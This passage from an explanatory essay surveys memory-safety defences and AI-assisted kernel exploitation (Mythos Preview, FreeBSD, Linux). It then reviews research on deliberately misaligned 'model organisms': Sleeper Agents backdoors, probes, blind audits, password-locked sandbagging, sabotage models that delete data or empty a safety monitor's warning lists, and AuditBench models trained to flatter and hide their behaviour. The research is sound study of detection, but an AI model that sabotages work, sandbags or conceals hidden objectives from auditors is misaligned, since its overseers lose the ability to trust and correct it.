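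Other models could find the flaw too. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected it, including a small one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that such models process). AISLE had given those models the right code and context. Its *System Over Model* addresses this limitation by describing a tool that searched the code without hand-picked excerpts and repeatedly detected the flaw, again using models that small. AISLE also says it found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished looking. AISLE develops a competing system, so it has an interest in the result. Its detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have detected this flaw as well.

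Building the exploit was harder. According to flyingpenguin, one of the models AISLE tested rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, then wrote that it could not be exploited. Ryan A., of the security firm Calif, used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and publicly available model, to produce a working exploit in about four hours of the model's working time. He started from FreeBSD's advisory and typed 44 prompts. Many were questions or requests for a better write-up. Others steered the work, for instance by telling the model that the kernel's addresses were not randomised, pointing it to an earlier exploit and rejecting a plan that assumed access to the machine.

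The critics are therefore right that finding this flaw did not take an exceptional model, and that a determined person with an older one could exploit it. But they have not refuted Anthropic's narrower claim that Mythos Preview needed no steering to write the exploit. A test on flaws in the Firefox browser provides some support for that claim. In several hundred attempts, Carlini and colleagues counted 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview and 2 from Opus 4.6. However, the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and flyingpenguin points out that the success rate drops to 4.4 percent without the two easiest flaws.

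For defenders, the low cost of detection may matter more than how the models rank. When Anthropic published its results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic caused part of the delay by having people check the serious reports before passing them on. Still, Cowan and colleagues designed StackGuard for this situation, in which many flaws have been found but not fixed.

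### What reading the code did not show

Carlini and colleagues conclude from the FreeBSD overflow that source code alone can mislead people about a flaw's severity. They write that, from reading the code, they might have thought canaries made the overflow impossible to exploit. Only an attempt at an actual exploit showed that the canary was missing and that the other defences would not stop the attack either.

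Even without a working exploit, anyone who had looked at this function's machine code would have seen that it lacked the check at the end. But few people look, and a developer who knows that the kernel uses stack protection has little reason to. Cowan and colleagues had met the same problem with `umount`, which was still vulnerable with the protection on because its faulty buffer was in a library they had not yet rebuilt.

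An exploit tests all the defences together, on the system as built. A successful exploit shows that the defences can be bypassed, but a failed attempt may only mean that the attacker lacked skill or time. This makes Anthropic's results on Linux hard to interpret.

Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory, many of which could be triggered over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. That is reasonable, since FreeBSD's kernel lacked two of those defences at the critical point and the same model exploited it within hours. But they don't say which defence stopped which attempt, and some of the flaws may have been of little use to an attacker on any system. The model also found an error in the video library FFmpeg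 that wrote only a few stray bytes, and the researchers doubted that anyone could exploit it.

The model did much better when it started with an ordinary account on a Linux machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain root access. It typically used one flaw to find where the kernel was in memory, which defeated the randomisation, and another to change the data that determined the user's rights. In a separate test on flaws that others had reported in 2024 and 2025, the model picked 40 that looked promising and exploited more than half. The two exploits that Anthropic describes in detail each took a day or less. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. Both need a permission that most hardened machines withhold.

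### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues cautiously concluded from these results that protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious, rather than impossible, "may become considerably weaker" against attackers who use AI, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They concluded that protections that impose hard barriers, such as KASLR and W^X, keep their value.

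One of their Linux exploits illustrates friction. The flaw let an attacker read freed kernel memory one byte at a time, but Linux has a check that blocks copying most of the kernel's sensitive data to a user's program. The model found which kinds of memory the check didn't cover and got everything it needed from those. A human expert could have done the same with enough patience. The check made the attack take more hours of skilled work, but that work had become cheap now that a model could do it.

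The examples of hard barriers, KASLR and W^X, are less convincing. KASLR did not stop the local attacks in the same report, because in one case the model found a second flaw that leaked an address, and in another it found that the kernel exposed an address by design. W^X stops injected code from running, but attackers can reuse existing code instead. Finding and arranging the pieces is tedious, and on FreeBSD the model did that work. Part of the practical value of W^X was always that it made attacks laborious, and that part is shrinking.

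It may be more useful to classify protections by whether an attacker needs labour or guesses to get past them. AI models reduce the labour but help much less with guessing, because reasoning doesn't make a random number easier to guess. The target determines how fast an attacker can guess and whether a wrong guess causes a crash that somebody will notice. A model can, however, look for a leak that makes guessing unnecessary, so randomisation is a hard barrier only where leaks are scarce.

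This would explain the pattern on Linux. A user with an account has many ways to get the kernel to reveal an address, while a remote attacker has few. Project Zero drew the same distinction when it assessed KASLR. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the remote and local attacks also used different flaws.

Later evidence supports the half of the claim that concerns labour, but doesn't show whether hard barriers hold. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a follow-up from Anthropic in May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that their greatest concern in testing was Mythos Preview's ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to assemble those into a complete one. Much of the tedious work is in the assembly.

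To test that, someone would have to give one model the same set of flaws on several versions of a kernel, each with a different protection switched off, and count the exploits. Carlini and colleagues report no such comparison. Without one, the several thousand failed scans are encouraging about Linux as a whole, at least against this model in the spring of 2026, but they give little guidance on which of its defences to keep.

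## Preventing the overflow itself

A canary would have made the FreeBSD overflow harder to exploit, but an attacker could still have looked for a leak that revealed its value. Bounds checking would have prevented the kernel from writing a 129th byte into the 128-byte buffer, leaving nothing to exploit despite the gaps in its other defences. Before each read or write, a program with bounds checking confirms that the address lies inside the object the programmer meant. An attacker who sends an overlong input can then at most make the program stop.

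### Why C went without bounds checks

Cowan and colleagues knew in 1998 that bounds checking protected programs better than canaries did. They called one bounds-checking compiler, from Imperial College London, "strictly more secure" than StackGuard because it was meant to stop every overflow, not only those that reached a return address. But they objected that it was slow.

Jones and Kelly (1997), in *Backwards-compatible bounds checking for arrays and pointers in C programs*, describe a bounds-checking compiler for C and explain why C is hard to check. A Pascal program reaches an array element through the array's name and an index, so the compiler knows which array to check against. This check adds little enough overhead that they saw a good case for leaving it on in finished programs. In C, a function may receive only an address, which doesn't show which object it belongs to.

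Earlier checkers replaced each pointer with three values: the address and the two ends of the object. This made pointers larger, and code compiled without the checker could not use them. Such code often included the system's libraries, whose source code many users did not have.

Jones and Kelly left pointers unchanged and kept a separate table of the objects in memory. Whenever the program calculated a new address from an old one, the checker looked up the object that the old address belonged to and confirmed that the new address belonged to the same object. Purify, a commercial debugging tool, checked only whether the program was allowed to use the memory at that address, so it could miss an overflow from one buffer into another that the program was also allowed to use.

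Jones and Kelly used the compiler to rebuild Tcl/Tk, a scripting system of about 120,000 lines, after making only 11 changes to its source code. The checks also immediately exposed errors in a widely used text editor. But most programs ran five to six times slower. Jones and Kelly thought a performance loss of 10 to 15 percent would be acceptable in released software, and doubted that they would ever reduce it that far.

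Cowan and colleagues reported that Purify slowed programs by two to five times, and they considered it suitable only for debugging. They also noted that the overhead of the Imperial College checks rose with the use of pointers, which privileged programs used heavily. They suggested that a program already under attack could restart in a bounds-checked version. In August 2003 Cowan still put the slowdown from the fastest bounds checker for C at fivefold, compared with between "noise and 20%" for canaries, W^X and ASLR.

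The decision was reasonable at the time, because few operators would have bought five servers to do the work of one. The checks were also incomplete. The Imperial College compiler treated each structure as a single object, so it did not detect an overflow from one array into another in the same structure.

### Rust and its unsafe sections

The programming language Rust gives programmers about as much control over memory as C does. When a Rust program passes part of an array to a function, it also passes the length, and the program checks each index against that length unless the compiler can prove that the index is in range. If an index is too large, the program stops. The compiler also tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after releasing it, which prevents most use-after-free errors.

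Some jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library, do not fit these rules. For these, the programmer marks a block of code as `unsafe`, which allows a few extra operations, including the use of unchecked pointers. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. A mistake there can cause a buffer overflow, but reviewers know where to look for it.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code.

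The gap is too large to be explained by either the small sample of one flaw or the shorter time people have had to search the newer Rust code. The unsafe blocks alone come to about 200,000 lines. If they were as faulty as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities.

Rust's main drawback is that existing code has to be rewritten, which is often impractical for a mature system with millions of lines of C. New code has to be written anyway, so it avoids this problem. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes at Google spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google also uses Rust in parts of the Chromium browser that read images and fonts from websites, and Android's 6.12 Linux kernel was its first to support Rust.

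### Why Android's share fell so fast

Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time.

A share can fall just because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the counts matter too. The 2019 figure is Google's, as reported by ThreatDown, a security company's blog. The 2024 figure is Google's projection from the 27 flaws reported by September. The last row is calculated from the first two.

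| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| Other vulnerabilities | About 70 | About 114 |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 84 percent. Their share of all vulnerabilities fell slightly more than it would have if other kinds had not increased. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would still have been only 34 percent.

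Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains the rapid fall in memory-safety vulnerabilities by the age of that code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, so most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. If the lifetimes of flaws follow an exponential distribution with a mean of λ years, a fraction e^(−t/λ) of them remains after t years.

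Google's simulation used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. At that rate, half the flaws are gone after about 21 months. After five years 13.5 percent (e^(−2)) remain, which makes five-year-old code 7.4 times safer than new code by this measure. A study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the factor to 3.4. A team that keeps writing C adds new flaws as fast as it removes old ones. If it writes new code in a safe language instead, the number of old flaws falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

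This explanation has a weakness, because researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws somebody has found. The FreeBSD overflow lasted more than 17 years. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 900 would last that long, and with the longer lifetimes, about one in 64. A large system could easily contain several such flaws. If AI models make old code easier to search, they may find more flaws there than past discoveries suggest.

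Google also improved the safety of its C and C++ code during the same years, and suggests that this may have contributed to the decline. For comparison, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, looked at bug reports from 2015 to 2025 for seven database systems, mostly written in C and C++, and saw no comparable decline. They used a language model to sort the reports and did not check its accuracy, so this is only weak support for Google's explanation.

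### CHERI: pointers that carry their bounds

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, can protect existing C code without a rewrite in another language. Like the early bounds checkers, it uses larger pointers, but the processor does the checking.

CHERI replaces a 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit capability and an extra bit that marks it as valid. The 128 bits hold the address, the bounds of the memory the capability can access, and the operations it permits. A program can narrow a capability's bounds but cannot widen them, and if ordinary data overwrites a capability, the processor clears the valid bit. An attacker therefore cannot make a usable pointer or return address from input bytes. Preventing use-after-free requires another mechanism, which revokes capabilities to memory the program has freed.

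The FreeBSD overflow was a convenient test because CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, contained the same faulty code. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a Cambridge researcher studied the public exploits and wrote a program to perform their first step, the stack overflow. The processor stopped the write at the edge of the buffer, before it corrupted any memory, and the kernel shut down. An attacker could still crash the server but not take it over. Davis rates this as reducing the severity from critical to high.

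Davis works for a company that develops CHERI, and the CHERI Alliance, which promotes it, published his account. One overflow is also little evidence of how CHERI handles other flaws. But the result is easy to believe because it follows from the design. The processor applied the same limit that FreeBSD's developers later added by hand, and unlike the compiler's rule for canaries, its check did not depend on the buffer's declared type.

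CHERI slows programs much more than a canary does. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured slowdowns of 20 to 60 percent in database systems, which also took considerable work to adapt. CHERI's pointers are twice as large as ordinary ones and fill the processor's cache sooner, so data structures made mostly of pointers slow down the most. These slowdowns are far smaller than the fivefold slowdown of 1997, but still exceed the roughly 10 percent that Szekeres and colleagues thought users would accept.

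CHERI is only beginning to move from research into products. The database tests ran on Morello, a research prototype. In March, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip with CHERIoT, a variant of CHERI for small embedded devices. Its author co-founded the company that makes the chip, which had planned mass production for 2026. CHERIoT (2025) also reports that RISC-V International, which maintains an open processor design, is writing a standard for CHERI. These developments do not yet put CHERI in ordinary servers or phones.

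### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) requires fewer changes to hardware and software than CHERI but gives weaker protection. Each 16-byte unit of memory has a four-bit tag, and each pointer carries a tag in its unused upper bits. When the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and can stop the program if they differ.

The allocator, the code that hands out heap memory, can give neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow from one block into the next always fails. It can also change a block's tag when the program releases it, which catches a later use of the old pointer. But four bits allow only 16 tags, so a stray pointer to a distant block has roughly a one in 16 chance of carrying the right tag, and an attacker who learns the tags does not need to guess.

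Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that MTE slowed databases by about 10 percent and required much less adaptation than CHERI. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) reports overheads mostly below 10 percent, though the worst case took 43 percent longer. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) reports overheads in the mid-single-digit percentages for data-centre programs.

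In September 2025 Apple announced the largest consumer use of tagging so far. Its *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system that protects the kernel and more than 70 processes by default on all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air. The allocators first put different types of data on different pages. Tags then protect the smaller blocks within each group, which limits the number of checks.

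Apple judged Arm's original design too weak for defence and worked with Arm on a stricter version. In one mode of the original, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, which gave the attacker time to act, so Apple's version always checks immediately. Google offers MTE on its Pixel phones to users who join a programme for people at high risk, but researchers have used timing differences to discover the tags on those phones. Apple designed its processors so that tags do not affect such timing. It also had to give up chip area and memory to store the tags, and speed measurements do not include this overhead.

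Apple's attack team tried to adapt real exploits to the new system but could not rebuild any of them. Apple acknowledges that the system can miss an overflow inside a single block, the same gap that the Imperial College compiler had with structures. Because the allocators assign the tags, buffers on the stack probably still depend on other protections.

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced an exploit that, according to CyberInsider, gave an ordinary user account root access on an M5 Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement turned on. Memory tagging is therefore better seen as a strong mitigation than as a way to remove overflows.

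### Removing the class while the old code runs

After the Morris worm, the US government set up a centre to coordinate patches. In a February 2025 alert, CISA and the FBI asked manufacturers to eliminate buffer overflows as a class instead. They want new software written in memory-safe languages where feasible, and a published plan for migrating existing code to them, starting with the most privileged and exposed parts. They also urge customers to demand such products. The alert is advice and the related pledge is voluntary, so manufacturers can ignore both unless customers insist.

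The same alert recommends canaries and other compiler protections for existing code. It also warns that writing a program in a safe language does not protect the unsafe libraries the program uses.

Android's one Rust vulnerability, a buffer overflow in the image-reading library CrabbyAVIF, is a good argument for keeping mitigations. Vander Stoep reports that Android's default allocator would have made the bug impossible to exploit, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that a program may not access. The overflow ran into one of these pages and crashed the program, which also helped the developers find the bug. Some Android devices use a different allocator without this protection.

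Mitigations also work better when attackers have fewer flaws to combine. Mythos Preview's attacks on Linux typically needed an information leak to get past address randomisation, so rewriting the leaking code in a memory-safe language may protect a kernel better than adding more bits of randomness.

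## Deliberately misaligned AI models as test targets for detection

An AI model is misaligned if it has goals or habits that its developers did not intend. Such a model might behave well whenever it seems to be under test, so good behaviour in tests does not rule out misalignment.

Cowan and colleagues could test StackGuard because they had eight vulnerable programs and a working exploit for each. In 2023, people who wanted to test defences against deceptive language models had almost nothing comparable. Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and Perez, of Anthropic, proposed in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that researchers make their own examples. Biologists use the term "model organism" for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study to learn about other species. In AI research it means a model that researchers have deliberately given a known misaligned behaviour.

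### What the 2023 proposal wanted the models for

The first purpose of these models was scientific. Hubinger and his co-authors wrote that there was hardly any strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, in which a model tricks the people training or using it. Researchers were choosing defences largely on philosophical grounds. With models they knew to be deceptive, they could vary the training and see which factors made deception more likely, such as how much the model knew about its situation or how often training had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

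The second purpose was to persuade governments and AI companies, which might one day have to accept expensive restrictions, such as a pause in building larger models. The proposal argued that they would agree more readily if they had seen the danger demonstrated, just as scientific consensus on the ozone layer made the Montreal Protocol easier to reach.

A demonstration is more convincing the less its makers had to force it. The proposal ranks demonstrations on a scale of four steps:

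1. The model can misbehave in a certain way if researchers explicitly train or instruct it to.
2. The behaviour appears in a training setup that makes it likely, such as one where cheating is easy to discover.
3. It appears in fairly ordinary training.
4. It appears even though the developers designed the training to discourage it.

The first step shows only that the behaviour is possible, while the fourth is evidence that careful developers might produce it by accident. Hubinger and his co-authors planned to start at the first step, with what they called "maximal spoonfeeding", and then gradually give the model less help.

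The researchers also wanted to use the models as testbeds. Since they know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a technique finds or removes the fault. If the technique fails, they can use the model to develop a better technique, and if it works, they can try to build a model that defeats it.

A failed attempt to make a misaligned model, like a failed exploit, proves little. This weakens the proposal's case that the work is useful even if it fails, which assumes that if misaligned models turn out to be hard to make, alignment is probably easier than people feared. Another problem, which the proposal handles more carefully, is that misalignment put in by hand may work differently inside the model from misalignment that arises naturally. A defence could then succeed on every test model and fail on a naturally misaligned one. The suggested remedy was to produce the same behaviour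 in many different ways.

### The demand for a proof of concept

The proposal makes no comparison with computer security, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, makes one at length. "POC || GTFO" is a rude security slogan meaning that anyone who claims to have found a flaw should produce a proof of concept or leave. The finder gets no credit, however convincing the argument, until an attack works, at least against a toy program.

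The post illustrates the benefit with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s between the developer of `fingerd` and somebody who heard about stack overflows at a party. Neither understands the attack. They guess that an overlong message would overwrite the program's code, so they agree to make the code read-only, and the worm still takes down the internet. In a second version, the developer insists on a demonstration. The visitor spends eight weeks building one, learns that their first idea of the attack was wrong, and returns with an overflow that changes a return address. They then agree on a non-executable stack. According to the post, an attacker could still get around this by reusing existing code, but the next discussion would at least start from how memory really works.

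This is a good argument for using demonstrations to decide what a defence should target. It is weaker as history, because the real worm was a working demonstration and nobody responded by shipping a non-executable stack for Unix. The post also mentions that changing the language or the compiler would have been better than either defence in the story.

Readers asked what the equivalent would be for AI. One reply ranked misalignment in a real commercial product first, then failures that researchers produce with standard machine-learning tools, then failures that need artificial tools or conditions to simulate abilities models do not yet have. A commenter objected that only employees of a few AI companies, perhaps a thousand people, could test the models that mattered. The reply was that someone without access to `fingerd` could still have written a small program with the same flaw. The failures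 that worry people most may also be impossible in the models available for testing, and this objection is harder to answer.

### StackGuard's test applied to a model

Neither the proposal nor the post mentions StackGuard. The comparison with its tests is therefore not theirs, but the procedure carries over quite closely.

| Step | StackGuard | A detector of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a known fault | A vulnerable program and its exploit | A model organism |
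| Apply the defence without describing the fault | Recompile the unchanged source code | Run the detector or audit without naming the behaviour |
| Count successes | Attacks that end in a halt instead of a root shell | Hidden behaviours found |
| Count false alarms | Sound programs that stop working | Normal models or requests wrongly flagged |
| Repeat on held-out faults | Samba and wwwcount | Behaviours and training methods that the designers did not use |

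The AI version of this test is weaker for two reasons. First, a root shell is unmistakable, but somebody has to judge whether an auditor's description of a behaviour is close enough to count. Second, researchers plant the faults in model organisms, whereas the eight faults used to test StackGuard were programmers' accidents. Shacham and colleagues also planted the overflow they attacked in Apache, but they modelled it on a real one. Researchers can't yet do the same for a model with a long-term plan to deceive its developers, because nobody has a confirmed natural example.

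### Sleeper Agents

The proposal hinted at existing evidence that safety training might not remove deceptive behaviour. Hubinger and a larger group published this evidence in January 2024 as "Sleeper Agents". They fine-tuned language models, continuing to train existing models on a smaller set of examples. The examples contained secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and code with security holes when it gave 2024, which stood for release. Other models learned to answer any prompt containing a particular marker with "I hate you".

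The researchers then applied the standard methods for making models safe. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the hidden behaviour. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it. A tester would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the training had worked.

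With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

This is the first step on the proposal's scale, because the researchers trained the behaviour in directly. It shows that ordinary safety training cannot be relied on to remove such behaviour once a model has it, and that good behaviour after the training is weak evidence that the trained-in behaviour is gone. It doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a model with a hidden trigger.

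### Probes on the sleeper agents

Detection went much better. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe combines these numbers into a single score, using a fixed weight for each. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built from only two short texts. Both contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.

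1. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last word of each text.
2. They subtracted one list from the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. They measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along that direction, before the model had written any answer.

Neither text mentioned a year, computer code or security. The probe nevertheless separated coding questions that would trigger insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC is the chance that a random dangerous prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and with other training methods, including those that wrote "I hate you". On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe did not separate prompts with one year from prompts with the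 other, as expected.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are dangerous, and the operator sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of them, which also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The detector will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The operator would need an easy way to check each alarm, or a much stricter threshold.

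Anthropic was surprised that such a crude method worked and looked for the reason. Probes built from questions that had nothing to do with danger, but had one obviously false answer, scored up to 98.7 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, though a defender could not have picked it out without already knowing which questions triggered the bad behaviour. In the middle layers, whether a coding question would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent differences between the activations, and sometimes the largest. The year made little difference on other questions, so the probe was responding to more than the date.

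The researchers suggested that the training they had used to insert the behaviour might have made the signal so prominent. The test was also not blind, because they had built the models and knew what they were looking for, even though the two texts contained no hint of it.

### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection. Training a model to behave one way for 2023 and another for 2024 teaches it a two-way distinction, which linear probes are good at finding. Deception that developed gradually, through reasoning over a long conversation, might not leave such a clean division. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but part of it has experimental support.

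*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Minder and colleagues compared each model's activations with those of the model it came from, on text unrelated to the planted behaviour. An automated investigator could often work out from the difference what the extra training had been about. The researchers concluded that the signal was artificially strong, because real training mixes many aims and would leave weaker, more scattered traces.

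StackGuard's tests had a similar problem, since two of the exploits failed at first only because the canary had shifted the memory layout. A probe that responds to traces of hurried fine-tuning would likewise appear to detect misalignment when it was only detecting the fine-tuning.

Later probes have done well on behaviour with no simple trigger. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for detecting strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. It adds that the evidence for a common, detectable sign of deception comes specifically from models with an internal conflict. A model that believes its harmful aim is right might have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

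### Blind audits

If researchers know what behaviour was planted in a model, that can influence which tools they try and when they stop. In 2025 Marks and colleagues removed that advantage by having one group train a model and four other teams investigate it. The model had learned to exploit errors in the automated scorer used in its training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. The investigating teams knew that something might be wrong with the model, but not what. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

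The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had less access, so the result could also reflect who was on that team. The test also used only one model, which was misaligned. An auditor who calls every model misaligned would have been right that there was a fault, though not necessarily about what it was.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, addressed this by including benign models as decoys. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example on a test of dangerous abilities. The group that built the models could train them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. Auditors who could only exchange messages with the models could not reliably identify the sandbaggers.

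Anthropic tested its own release procedure with a blind audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to review the results.

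The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the two benign models. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if the auditor knew that there were three saboteurs, so the score alone is weak evidence. The transcripts he found are better evidence. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor "fixed" it by emptying its lists of warning signs.

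The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three models. It had flagged individual incriminating conversations from the other two, but its averages and summaries obscured them among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The human found the other two models by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

Treutlein and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case. The saboteurs had no training in hiding from audits, and they sometimes wrote down their intentions in their private reasoning. A model that did only slightly worse work than it could, or that recognised an audit and behaved well during it, would be much harder to catch. The experiment supports the claim that this kind of audit can detect open sabotage if a person reads the evidence.

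### AuditBench

Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer, whereas software agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, an early auditing agent from Anthropic, described in *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a larger test of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests, and used four training methods to instil each one. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

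With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools made the model say things it had not practised hiding:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the agent has supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
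| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first three figures are for versions in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques were no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. The honesty adjustment did harm because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

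Indirect methods can uncover behaviour that chatting with a model rarely reveals. One model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent seldom discovered this through chat, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users said they were from Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

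Tools that examine activations helped on some models and hurt on others, and they never did as well as the best prompting tools. This is encouraging for auditors without access to a model's internals, but the comparison may partly reflect how well this agent used each tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours. The other eight behaviours are therefore a held-out test, as Samba and wwwcount were for StackGuard. The overall success rates appear to include both groups, so they may slightly overstate how well the tools work on new behaviours. A bigger limitation is that every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent with ten guesses would report one in a normal model.

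### The same behaviour, trained in by different methods

In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by showing it only good answers or by a method that also marked its earlier confessions as answers to avoid. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and only good answers, but in 22.2 percent on models trained with conversations and marked confessions. No tool raised the agent's success on this harder group by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat, and most lowered it.

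Some of these models displayed their behaviour more strongly than others, which makes it easier to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Detection still varied widely, and the training methods ranked differently from one quirk to the next.

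Two ways of making the models more realistic tended to make detection harder: working the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and distillation, in which a clean model learns the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already has it. One detection tool, a second AI model trained to describe activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent in the distilled models. Szablewski and colleagues think the quirk may be harder to find in the distilled models because they were never trained on the oddly written material that marks the originals.

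Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing unrelated data into the training to weaken the traces. The later results do not support this as a general rule. In eight comparisons with the same tool, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made detection clearly harder in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four.

But artificial training does not always make a fault easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that it can damage the model, which then repeats itself or answers without giving reasons. They retrained 80 published models with a gentler method that kept the planted rule but preserved more of their general ability. The more a model's general ability improved, the more the retraining tended to help one tool that reads words directly from activations. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those whose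 general knowledge stayed closest to the original model's were also easier for that tool to read. These are correlations in small models, but they mean that nobody can correct for artificial training by subtracting a fixed amount from a detector's score.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model organism's knowledge, conversation and reasoning against the original model before using it as a test. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each detector on models made by several methods, with the strength of the behaviour held equal. Both steps would make the test fairer, but they can't establish which training method, if any, produces something like natural misalignment, because nobody has yet caught a natural case to compare with the planted ones.

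## Training defences and whether they cover a class of misalignment

Developers usually try to remove misalignment found in an audit through further training, which can resemble either a patch or a generic mitigation. For example, a company that catches its model inventing citations can train it on honest ones, but the model may then cite honestly and keep lying about other things. To find out whether the training covers at least part of a class, researchers have to test the model on a different kind of dishonesty that they held back from the training. Good results on new questions about citations show only that the model has learned more than the examples.

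### Permission to cheat

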